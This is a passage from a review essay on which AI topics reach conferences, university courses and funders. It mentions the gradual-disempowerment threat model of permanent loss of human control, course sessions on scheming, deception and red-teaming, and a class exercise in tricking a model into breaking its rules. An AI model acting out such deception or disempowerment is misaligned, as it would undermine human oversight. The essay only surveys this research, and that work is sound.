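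Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. They also point out that aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent it.

The argument's best evidence for its third step comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Strong institutions may be able to survive a windfall if they exist beforehand, which would make the next few years more important than the argument suggests.

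*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both lack some of the mechanisms they need. This criticism seems fairer to the end of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to the beginning. It is fairly clear why a government might listen less to people it doesn't need, but much less clear how that leads to a country where people cannot feed themselves, or why nobody manages to stop it on the way.

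Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to slow the spread of AI. In a talk based on their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products people make with it, such as a program that helps write code. Individuals then try the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt later. He and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades. For instance, a hospital can't rely on a new diagnostic program until regulators approve it and staff reorganise their work.

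*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that AI's effects are hard to foresee, so institutions have to be able to adapt quickly, an approach it calls resilience. A later defence of the essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts resilience, which spreads defences across society, with attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, which depend on a single chokepoint. If governments don't invest in resilience, they may later have to take more drastic and less effective measures.

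*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that AI still isn't a continuation of earlier technologies. This is a good point, especially since AI might do some of the adapting itself, for example by rewriting an office's procedures. However, rapid progress in what models can do is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they expect most of the delay to come after invention.

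The views of Narayanan and Kapoor and of Kulveit and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because disempowerment could happen even if it took decades. The main dispute is whether competition would force institutions to drop the checks that slow AI down. This may depend on the institution, since a hospital loses little by waiting for approval if every other hospital has to wait too, while an army that waits may lose a war.

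Legal scholars tend to start with what agencies already do. Farrell cites Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, who suggest that a new era of "artificially intelligent regulation" may be at hand, although many American agencies have so far only experimented with AI. In this kind of regulation, an agency gives software a goal, the software sorts people according to that goal, and officials act on the result. Optimists like that somebody has to write the goal down, because this makes the trade-offs easier to see than in ordinary guidelines. Pessimists object that it is often impractical to retrace how the software reached a particular decision. Both can be right, since a tax office might openly set its software to recover as much money as possible per audit and still be unable to give a baker a useful explanation of why she was selected.

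Legal scholars have also taken up the argument that AI is a normal technology. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against laws on catastrophic harms does not extend to present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer expects "AI as Normal Technology" to become a slogan among lawyers and policy specialists, as "Code is Law" did. If so, the slogan may have more influence than the details of the argument on which questions they consider worth studying.

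### Where the research appears

Most of this work seems to appear in journals, preprints and reports rather than at conferences. Dafoe's agenda came from a research institute, Kulveit and colleagues posted a preprint, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Farrell wrote for the Annual Review of Political Science.

The closest available count of AI articles in political science also includes other fields. Argyle and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for AI-related terms in ten fields and found fewer than 150 articles from 2014 and more than 8,500 from 2025. For comparison, articles on polarisation, a fashionable subject for years, peaked at about 2,300 in 2025.

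Most of the 8,500 articles probably have nothing to do with institutions, since the ten fields include psychology and neuroscience and the search also picks up articles that only use AI to analyse data. But if even one in fifty did, that would be 170 articles in a single year, compared with 25 conference papers on public-sector AI in six years. There seems to be no separate count for the leading political science journals or for law reviews.

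Lendvai (2025), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Journalism*, provides a narrower count for the press, analysing 269 Scopus articles from 2017 to 2024. This literature is small, and some of it presumably covers AI as a newsroom tool rather than its effects on newspapers. Silva and Oduro have no category for the press, only one for misinformation and public discourse.

Farrell nevertheless complains that political scientists have had "remarkably little to say" about AI. He acknowledges that some study its political consequences, but says that few engage with how it works. His complaint does not necessarily conflict with the 8,500 articles, because the search also covered nine other fields and did not separate studies of AI from studies that use it.

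Political scientists are now trying to catch up. The American Political Science Association (2026) set up its task force on AI in autumn 2025 to lay a foundation for empirical research on how AI affects politics and government. More than 60 scholars contributed to the resulting book, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (American Political Science Association, 2027). Cambridge University Press will publish it in January 2027 and describes it as the first comprehensive assessment across the discipline. According to Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?*, the editors released a draft early because the subject changes so fast.

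### Why so little of it reaches AI conferences

A lack of data is one possible explanation. Farrell says governments in the United States, China, India and Europe have been slow to use AI, and he finds no real large-scale example of AI-enhanced democracy. Some of his evidence is old, such as a survey from before ChatGPT in which 6% of American firms used AI. Online platforms use AI far more than governments do, but researchers have trouble getting their data.

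This explains why there are few measurements, but not why there is little theory. Alignment researchers publish papers about systems that don't exist yet, and economists model future economies. A deeper difficulty, according to Kulveit and colleagues, is that nobody has a good external standard for how well a state serves its people. Machine-learning researchers can easily report a two-point rise in a model's accuracy, but they have no comparable number for a court's independence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

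Another explanation is that no single discipline covers the subject. Kulveit and colleagues list economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory as relevant, and a reviewer who knows all seven would be hard to find. Farrell thinks political scientists have left AI's workings to computer scientists, partly because the technology is complex and partly because the debate has focused on whether AI will match individual human intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi try to create a "common space" where social scientists and computer scientists can discuss AI's social consequences.

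The lack of an academic home is probably the best explanation, because it accounts for both the small number of conference papers and the scattering of the rest. But much of the evidence comes from people who want to build such a home, and so have a reason to stress that it is missing. Fairness research also had no home in computer science until researchers found problems they could state mathematically, so this topic may lack a home partly because it lacks such problems.

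The remaining explanation is that many researchers doubt AI will become powerful enough to change institutions much. This could well explain why few of them study the permanent loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It doesn't explain why they neglect more ordinary effects that need no great advance in AI, such as a benefits office that stops making exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known sceptics of sudden change, yet they consider the adaptation of institutions central. Dafoe, who took superhuman AI seriously, thought questions about domestic politics mattered less if such AI came soon. A strong belief in rapid progress may therefore have kept some researchers away from the subject too.

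## What university courses teach

AI ethics courses regularly cover questions that AI conferences rarely publish on, including how automation affects work. One reason may be that lecturers can choose a topic without having to convince reviewers that it is significant. But few technical AI courses include any ethics, and almost half of the 250 computer science degree programmes reviewed in *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* offered no course on computing ethics.

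### Courses before ChatGPT

Most of the early evidence comes from a public list of technology-ethics syllabi that Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado compiled from lecturers' contributions. Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 of these syllabi in 2020. They found that courses used "ethics" to cover topics ranging from privacy and bias to moral theories and professional conduct, and that many also covered law and policy.

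The same team of Garrett, Beard and Fiesler then looked at AI courses in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (2020). They combined the AI courses on the list with others from an earlier search of 186 AI, machine-learning and data-science courses at 20 top-ranked American departments. This gave them 31 courses on AI ethics and 20 technical courses that mentioned ethics.

Bias came up in 87% of the ethics courses, often through the COMPAS case. Automation and robots followed at 71%, law and policy at 55%, and philosophy at 45%. Students read about self-driving lorries replacing truckers, and about whether people would still find meaning in a world without jobs.

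In the 20 technical courses, the most common topics by far were bias, fairness and privacy, perhaps because lecturers could treat them as mathematical problems. Most of these courses left ethics to the last two classes, and one planned to discuss it only "if time allows". Even so, they gave ethics more attention than most technical courses did, since only 12% of those in the earlier search mentioned any ethics-related topic, even by a generous count.

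The samples are far from representative, because lecturers who put their syllabi on a public list are probably more interested in teaching ethics than their colleagues are. A syllabus also doesn't show what happened in class.

In *Get Out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues sought a more international sample. They took 123 AI courses with English syllabi from Fiesler's list as it stood in January 2021 and added 43 others, for a total of 166 courses at 105 universities. About 70% were still in North America. Using a topic model, they identified five subjects in the syllabi: media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. They also counted verbs such as "create", "evaluate" and "remember" to see what lecturers wanted students to be able to do.

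Javed and colleagues concluded that universities train three kinds of people separately. Computer science departments train people to build AI, courses shared between departments train them to assess it, and humanities and law departments train them to govern it. Future engineers therefore learn little about whether a system is legal or socially desirable, and future lawyers learn to spot risks but not to weigh them against benefits.

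The differences between departments are smaller than these labels suggest. If the four kinds of department used a type of verb equally often, each would account for 25% of its use. Computer science accounts for 32% of the use of verbs about creating things, and the humanities for 25%. Both account for 22% of the use of verbs about understanding, although these ought to distinguish the humanities. Law accounts for 33%, but the sample has only five law courses. The departments differ more clearly in the subjects they cover, with media and society making up 31% of the content in humanities courses and 16% in computer science.

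### Syllabi since ChatGPT

The newest American count, *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026), covers 955 AI-related syllabi from top universities. Only 83, or 8.7%, included AI ethics. The two studies chose courses differently, and the older one accepted any mention of an ethics-related topic, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline from the earlier 12%. It still makes it unlikely that ethics has become a routine part of AI teaching.

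*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) examined 3,395 computing syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found substantive AI ethics content in 75, or 2.2%. This figure is lower than the American one at least partly because the study covered whole computing curricula rather than only AI courses. Of the 75 courses, 60% gave AI ethics a single session and about five were entirely about it. None listed an exam or assignment specifically on the subject. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions published detailed syllabi on their websites, so the true share could be higher or lower.

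Two smaller studies looked at what recent ethics courses leave out. *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education* (Hooper, 2026) sorted the 285 topics in 24 syllabi from 2023 to 2025, found through Google. About two-thirds of the topics concerned AI's effects on people and society, nine (3%) concerned the environment, and another nine concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI) or other distant possibilities.

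Hooper counted topics rather than courses, and nine topics could come from as many as nine of the 24 courses. The count therefore doesn't show that lecturers lost interest in the future of AI, which had appeared in 26% of Garrett and colleagues' ethics courses.

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such courses address justice, which it defines as giving people what they need to remove the particular barriers they face. The researchers had a language model act in turn as a lecturer, a department chair, an internal reviewer and an external reviewer, and score 24 American syllabi on 20 criteria. "Fairness", "ethics" and "impact" were among the most common words in the syllabi, but "justice" was not. Graduate courses scored higher than undergraduate ones on most criteria, though only six of the courses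 were for undergraduates.

The scores call for some caution because the four evaluators were one model with four sets of instructions. At one point the model reported more syllabi than the researchers had given it, and they checked its counts by hand. The finding about the word "justice" is easier to trust than the scores, but a course can deal with unjust barriers without using the word.

### How often the five topics appear

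Only two of these studies report shares of courses for categories close to the five topics. Most of the matches are loose.

| Topic | 31 American AI ethics courses (Garrett and colleagues) | 75 Indian courses with some AI ethics (Mittal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Bias: 87% | Algorithmic bias and fairness: 18% |
| Alignment | Future of AI: 26% | AI safety and robustness: 16% |
| Labour automation | Automation and robots: 71% | Social impact and justice: 8% |
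| Normative questions | Philosophy and morality: 45% | Ethical frameworks and moral reasoning: 24% |
| Institutional effects | Law and policy: 55% | Accountability and policies: 32% |

The American percentages are higher for every topic, as one would expect, since a course devoted to AI ethics has a whole term for the subject, while most of the Indian courses had one session on it. Fairness ranked first in the American courses. In the Indian courses, a category that combined privacy, law and data governance ranked first with 42%, and fairness came behind accountability and moral reasoning.

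No study has counted how many courses teach alignment. The "Future of AI" category includes superintelligence but also future jobs, and the safety category in the Indian data is mostly about reliability and resistance to attack. Garrett and colleagues put the possibility that AI threatens human existence under philosophy, so their 26% figure may miss some relevant teaching.

The labour figures are upper limits. "Automation and robots" includes autonomous weapons and robot rights, and the Indian category covers policing and healthcare as well as employment. Even if only a third of the 22 American courses in the category discussed jobs, that would be nearly a quarter of all the ethics courses, a far larger share than labour has of conference papers. (Giving one class on a subject is much easier than doing research on it, so some gap is natural.)

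Moral philosophy is common in these courses, but often in a loose sense. Only two of the 31 American syllabi mentioned traditional theories such as utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. The others listed subjects such as human responsibility, dignity or the meaning of life.

Nobody has measured how much courses teach about AI's effects on institutions. Law and policy classes mostly cover rules for AI, such as European data-protection law. Garrett and colleagues found another category, "consequences of algorithms", in 45% of courses, but it includes targeted advertising as well as effects on democracy.

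Even AI policy is rarely taught outside ethics courses. *The AI Policy Module* (Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "nearly entirely absent" from computer science teaching. This is consistent with the 55% in the table, which covers only AI ethics courses.

### Alignment courses

Universities have started to offer courses dedicated to alignment. In winter 2024, *About This Course* (2024) described a new graduate course as, to its teacher's knowledge, only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course. Three of the other four were less than six months old.

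Three examples show how much the contents vary:

- **Princeton, COS 598.** Hazan's seminar, whose readings run to 2023, covered how models' abilities grow with scale, how rewards shape a system's goals, ethics, red-teaming and other attacks, game theory, interpretability, what AGI could mean for the economy and for computer security, and criticism of the idea of AI risk.
- **Harvard, CS 2881R.** After an introduction, Barak (2025), in *CS 2881R*, scheduled sessions on training language models, attacks and security, model specifications, content policies, AI that improves itself, capabilities versus safety, scheming and deception, economic impacts, interpretability, emotional reliance and persuasion, military and surveillance uses, and possible futures.
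- **MIT, C42.** Zacka and Flanigan, in *C42 AI Alignment*, combine political theory with computer science. Their topics are decision rules based on bureaucracy versus AI, the concept of values, fairness and welfare objectives, pluralism and democratic input, and whether technical methods can capture people's considered judgments.

Hazan explicitly left out fairness because other Princeton courses covered it. Barak's schedule has no session on fairness either. Dividing the topics this way is reasonable if students take both kinds of course, but those who take only one may learn about just one set of problems.

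The Princeton and Harvard courses include economics. Barak's session covered worker replacement, productivity, inequality and policy responses, with OpenAI's chief economist as guest lecturer. Lecturers seem to think alignment students should know about AI's effect on jobs, even though safety researchers write little about it.

The MIT course comes closest to combining the topics. A student might ask whether a benefits office should rely on officials who can make exceptions or on software that treats everyone alike, and then ask how to find out what the public would want. The course is open to undergraduates in any subject, while Barak requires experience with proofs, probability and machine learning.

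By contrast, Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* deals with making a future superintelligence follow its operator's intent. Its course page lists what it excludes: bias, conflicting human preferences, misinformation, misuse, the moral status of a superintelligence, and how to organise society once one exists, including governance, redistribution and retraining. These exclusions cover much of the other four topics.

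Students outside computing can take other courses. At Stanford, Persily, Reich and colleagues teach AI governance in a course listed under law, computer science, communication and political science. A Davidson College course covers how AI changes markets, states and labour, then moral and political philosophy. According to its description, standard AI ethics courses become "too applied too fast". The description of Harvard's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026) begins with the question of which beings have moral status and says that ethics needs political theory to be useful in governance.

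### A survey of safety courses

*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, AAAI 2026) compared a handful of safety courses in the United States and Japan. In all the US courses, including those at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, students learned how models work, then studied safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and then designed tests or analysed failures. Tan and colleagues found that courses in Japan put more emphasis on ethics and general AI literacy and gave students less practice in testing systems.

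The contrast with Japan is less solid than it looks. Tan and colleagues call their survey illustrative, and one of the three Japanese entries is a course on AI and social justice, which wouldn't normally include attacks on a model. They also rate technical practice as limited in two of the six foreign entries in their table. One of these is Princeton's, although they write in the text that its students did coding projects.

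Some of this teaching happens outside ordinary degree courses. BlueDot Impact, a training non-profit, runs groups that study alignment or governance with a mentor. At Berkeley, students teach an introduction to AI safety. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* lasts one week. Its lectures are open to the whole university, but only one group of doctoral students can attend the practical sessions.

### What shapes a syllabus

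Lecturers tend to teach what they know and invite people they know. Barak also works part-time at OpenAI. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he discusses the potential conflict of interest, writing that he is more familiar with OpenAI's methods than with others and finds it easier to get speakers from there. Of the ten guest lecturers named in his schedule, eight work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none is listed with a university affiliation. These eight are among the people who know most about current models, but they are less obvious choices for a class on, say, whether AI companies have too much power.

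Accreditation only loosely determines what courses teach. American computing programmes that want accreditation must teach "professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities", as Garrett and colleagues report, but each university decides how. A general course on professional conduct could meet this requirement without mentioning AI.

CS2023, the computer science curriculum guidelines from the professional associations ACM, IEEE and AAAI, gave more specific guidance. According to Mittal and colleagues, it makes AI ethics a core requirement and explicitly includes problems with generative AI such as deepfakes. Yet only 11% of the 75 Indian courses they studied covered such problems in 2025. The guidelines were still fairly new, and universities can take years to revise a degree.

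Textbooks may further slow changes in what courses teach. More than 90% of the 75 Indian courses listed no reading specifically on AI ethics and relied on standard technical books. Lecturers in the United States have more to choose from, but Andrews and colleagues found little agreement on what to assign. The most common main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, appeared in four of 24 courses, followed by *Fairness and Machine Learning* in three. Alignment was even harder to teach from books. According to the winter 2024 course page, many basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate, and the teachers of Stanford's superintelligence course were writing their own notes as they taught it.

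Student demand can help a course get started. At Harvard, 274 people filled in an interest form for Barak's course, according to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, an account by its head teaching assistant. To select students, the staff asked applicants to reproduce a published safety result. The class had 65 students and an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, according to the university's evaluation (Harvard, 2025). The course also took money and work, as Barak offered up to about $500 per final project and the head assistant spent a great deal of time helping students with theirs.

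Student demand doesn't always determine what courses cover. Tan and colleagues reproduce a 2021 survey in which 58% of Japanese students named unemployment as their moral concern about AI and 6% named discrimination, but the seven-week safety course they then designed has no session on work. Weichert and colleagues report that 30–40% of computer science students are open to a career in AI policy, a subject their degrees barely cover.

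Weichert and colleagues tried to fill this gap with three lectures and an assignment in a graduate ethics course. Small groups either tricked a model into breaking its rules or adjusted one to follow an ethical principle. The students became more confident about discussing regulation, but most of their attitudes did not change measurably. An exercise like this fits easily into a technical course, because students learn about policy by working on a model.

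### Whether courses or conferences came first

Whether a topic reached courses or conferences first seems to vary. Fairness was a growing conference subject by 2018 and appeared in most AI ethics courses studied in 2020, so teaching and conference research on it probably developed at roughly the same time. Work and automation were already common in those courses, but the main conferences still publish very little on them. There isn't enough information to tell which came first for normative questions and institutional effects.

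Alignment courses seem to have multiplied in the second half of 2023, just before the number of safety papers at the conferences jumped in 2024. Researchers were submitting many of those papers while the first courses were running, so students from the courses can't have written many of them. Both increases more likely had the same causes, such as the release of ChatGPT. But the courses came years after the early preprints and forum posts on alignment.

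The evidence for all of this is weak. The date for alignment courses depends mainly on what one teacher happened to know. Each syllabus study covers a single time or a few years, and the studies' methods for selecting and classifying courses differ, so an apparent change from one study to another may only reflect the difference in method. Hooper mentions an earlier study with a colleague, Lunn, that compared syllabi from before and after ChatGPT and found some changes in topics. Even a study like that can't show when a topic was first taught, because a lecturer may discuss it for years before adding it to the syllabus.

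Following the same course over time would be more informative, and Princeton offers a small example. The spring 2025 syllabus for *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025) opens with almost the same questions as Hazan's, but with "safety risks" in place of "existential and social risks". The course kept economics and added a week on liability, regulation and the concentration of power. Students also debated research papers as conference reviewers, with two arguing for acceptance and two against. The new topics could reflect a change in the field or the change of teacher, and two syllabi are too few to tell which.

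## Funders, employers and governments

Researchers need salaries, grants and computers, and whoever provides these may influence what they study. Technology companies employ many AI researchers and pay for some university research. Philanthropists have supported AI safety since its early years, and governments pay for much of the remaining research. Money seems to affect what kind of fairness or safety research people do, but it is a weaker explanation for why AI conferences publish about 30 times as many papers on fairness as on labour.

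### Companies as employers

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in Science that companies increasingly dominate the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that AI research depends on. MIT IDE, where two of them worked, presents the article in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

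Companies still build nearly all the important models. Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies alone built 87 and universities alone built one. Publishing looks very different, since universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%. (That count covers AI publications of every kind, and companies are more visible at the leading conferences.)

These figures give a rough upper limit on the direct effect of company employment. If 38% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count had a company author and none of those were about labour, the other 62% would contain all 58 labour papers. Labour would then be the topic of 0.14% of the papers without a company author, compared with 0.08% of all papers, so university researchers working without companies would still be neglecting it.

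Companies could have a larger effect on what university researchers choose to study. A doctoral student who hopes for a company job can show a red-teaming paper to an employer that needs people to attack its own models. A study of how judges use AI drafts is less obviously useful to that employer. This explanation is plausible and fits the small number of papers on labour and institutions, but it needs testing, perhaps by comparing the thesis topics of students who joined companies with those of students from the same departments who did not.

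A shortage of computing power is a less convincing explanation for why some topics are neglected. It should push university groups that can't afford to train large models toward questions that need little computing, such as whose preferences a chatbot should follow, yet those topics have the fewest papers.

### Company money at universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. The tobacco industry's research council gave most of its money to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the industry steered scientists towards the basic biology of cancer. Much of this was good science, and tobacco companies could cite it in court as proof of their social responsibility. A funder can therefore change which questions scientists study without anyone falsifying a result. Abdalla and Abdalla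 do not claim that technology companies have the same intent, which they say they could not prove.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among professors with at least one recent paper on AI ethics and known funding, 19 of 33 (58%) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that this is higher than the 52% for all computer science professors, but it is the same as their figure for professors who work on AI of any kind (48 of 83, also 58%).

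Adding past jobs, internships and scholarships raises the figures to 97% for ethics and 88% for AI. The ethics figure is based on 33 people, and the funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unknown. If nearly everyone at these four universities has some tie to a company, such ties can't explain why one professor studies fairness and another studies image recognition. They could still make everyone a little less willing to study topics that companies dislike.

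Large technology companies also sponsored the ethics conference FAccT in each of its first three years. People with current or recent ties to these companies helped organise all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019.

Company grants are less common than the attention they get suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, analysed the funding acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022, roughly five times as many as companies. The company figure is a minimum, partly because company staff may not think of their salaries as funding to acknowledge. If the choice of topics reflects what funders want, public funders probably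 deserve more of the blame than they usually get.

### What companies publish

Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* that the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. At the ethics conferences FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, it stayed at roughly 20% to 23%. Of 519 companies that had published on AI, about a third had published anything on responsible AI.

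Company authors had more influence than these shares suggest, since they appeared on half of the 50 most-cited papers from the ethics conferences. But companies tended to take up certain topics only after universities had introduced them, which is some evidence that companies did not set the agenda.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared 391 responsible-AI papers by company staff with 10,408 by university researchers. Company staff wrote relatively more about explaining models, improving accuracy and algorithmic fairness, while university researchers wrote more about moral questions, human rights and the environment. These differences may partly reflect academic field rather than employer, because the university papers came from every department of 100 universities, including philosophy and law, and few companies employ philosophers. A comparison with university computer scientists alone would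 be fairer and would probably show a smaller difference.

Their classifier learned to recognize responsible AI from papers at the ethics conferences, so it may well have missed much alignment research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included alignment in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with one of a paper's ten authors got a tenth of the credit.

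By this count, 16% of company research and 12% of university research was about safety and reliability. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Companies therefore seem to favour alignment over fairness in the research they fund. But the difference between 12% and 16% is small compared with the growth of safety research at the conferences, where its share more than quadrupled in two years.

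Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk subjects. They found such words in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The percentages in the table are shares of each group's research on generative AI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
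| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Accuracy is the only subject that companies studied much more than universities did, relative to their output. Without it, the totals would be about 3% for companies and 5% for universities. Companies have a commercial reason to work on accuracy, because a chatbot that invents facts is hard to sell, but less reason to publish on how someone could use their chatbot to spread lies.

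The company figures probably understate what companies know. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents that companies release with new models, although these often report tests for persuasion or misuse. They also note that Google DeepMind published less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep results from competitors. Although the study covers neglected topics, job loss is not among its eight subjects.

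Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They also say research is harder because companies hold the records of how people use their products. Outsiders must rely on reported incidents and a few collections of chats. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it in an afternoon, but finding out how it changes people's work or opinions over a year takes data that companies rarely share.

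Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited samples of usage records and let accredited auditors see more, with legal protection for both sides. This would especially help research on labour and persuasion, but it would do little for research on normative questions, which rarely requires usage records.

### Philanthropy and AI safety

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the most prominent philanthropic funder in the tracker of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors credited it in 120 safety papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 papers are about 5% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text the tracker's makers could obtain.

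The tracker's makers also searched these papers for links to a longer list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, including some AI companies. The share of papers with a link fell from 56% in 2019 (5 of 9 papers) to 16% in 2026 (150 of 954).

Donor funding does not seem to explain most of the growth in safety research. About 800 of the 945 additional papers had no known link to a donor or to an organisation that donors support. Nine papers are a poor baseline, but this hardly matters, since papers with known links can't account for more than 150 of the increase. The tracker's makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations. Even if they had missed half of all the links, more than two-thirds of the 2026 papers would have none.

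Donors could still have had a large indirect influence. Suppose a foundation pays for a student's first summer of safety research. Three years later, with a university post and a government grant, she writes a paper on deceptive models and acknowledges only the grant. The tracker would not link that paper to the foundation. Donors also pay for courses, workshops, software and datasets that other researchers use. (The tracker itself had a small grant from BlueDot Impact, the training non-profit.) If this early support made the subject respectable enough for ordinary supervisors and public funders to take it up, a fall in the share of papers linked to donors would suggest that the donors had succeeded.

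Citations might help to distinguish between the two accounts. If donors started the growth, papers without a link to donors should build heavily on earlier papers that have one. If the growth came mainly from researchers who wanted to study chatbots, many papers should instead cite older work on fooling image classifiers or explaining models. The tracker's makers have suggested a similar analysis.

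Philanthropists support other topics too. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped fund Strauss and colleagues' study. Nobody seems to have counted how often papers on fairness or labour credit philanthropic funders, so it is unclear whether safety researchers receive more philanthropic money than most or their funding is just easier to trace.

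### The American fairness programme

A grant programme with a clear beginning and end should be a better test of what money does. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran one on fairness in AI together with Amazon. For the first round, NSF (2019) planned to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects. For the third and last, NSF (2021) set budgets of $600,000 to $1 million per project, and NSF (2022) announced 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counted 21 projects in the first two years and put the whole programme at $20 million, half of it from Amazon. (The final total was probably higher, because $20 million would leave only about $500,000 for each of the first 21 projects, and the 2019 call set a minimum of $750,000.)

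Brookings estimates NSF's share of this funding at $3.3 million a year, while NSF spends perhaps $100 million to $150 million on fundamental AI research. That is 2% to 3%, which happens to be close to fairness's share of conference papers.

There seems to be no count of the papers the programme produced, so any estimate of its effect is a guess. If each of the 34 projects led to five papers at the conferences in Silva and Oduro's count, the total would be 170, or about a tenth of the fairness papers from 2020 to 2025. In Stanford HAI's figures, fairness's share did not rise until 2024, although the first projects should have produced results well before then. The rise could be a delayed effect of the programme, but one American programme is unlikely to have caused much of it.

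Researchers had already made fairness a recognised subject before the programme funded it. In its first call, NSF cited the 2018 Philadelphia workshop on fairness, and FAccT already existed by then.

Funding may have had more effect on the kind of fairness research people did. NSF required projects to "show computational innovation" and expected the lead researcher to bring expertise in computer science. The topics it suggested included proofs that some fairness criteria are inconsistent with each other. A sociologist who wanted to study how a welfare office uses a risk score could have joined a project but would have had trouble leading one.

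The awards were more varied than the call might suggest. Five of the 13 titles from 2022 name a particular use, such as graduate admissions or juvenile justice, and one project took a "normative economic approach". In an earlier project, researchers asked the public which fairness criterion an algorithm for bail decisions should meet. Respondents slightly preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy for two racial groups.

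Amazon had no part in choosing the projects, and the grant holders Brookings contacted had no concerns about the selection. (Brookings discloses that NSF and Amazon are among its donors.) But according to the call, the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". That goal suits a company that sells AI, and a project on whether courts should use risk scores at all would have fitted it poorly.

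### Political changes in 2025

In 2025 the American and British governments gave some of these subjects less priority. On 14 February Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In March Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside research partners. In April NSF began cancelling grants, including many on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Within about a month it had cancelled more than a thousand, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It is unclear how many concerned AI.

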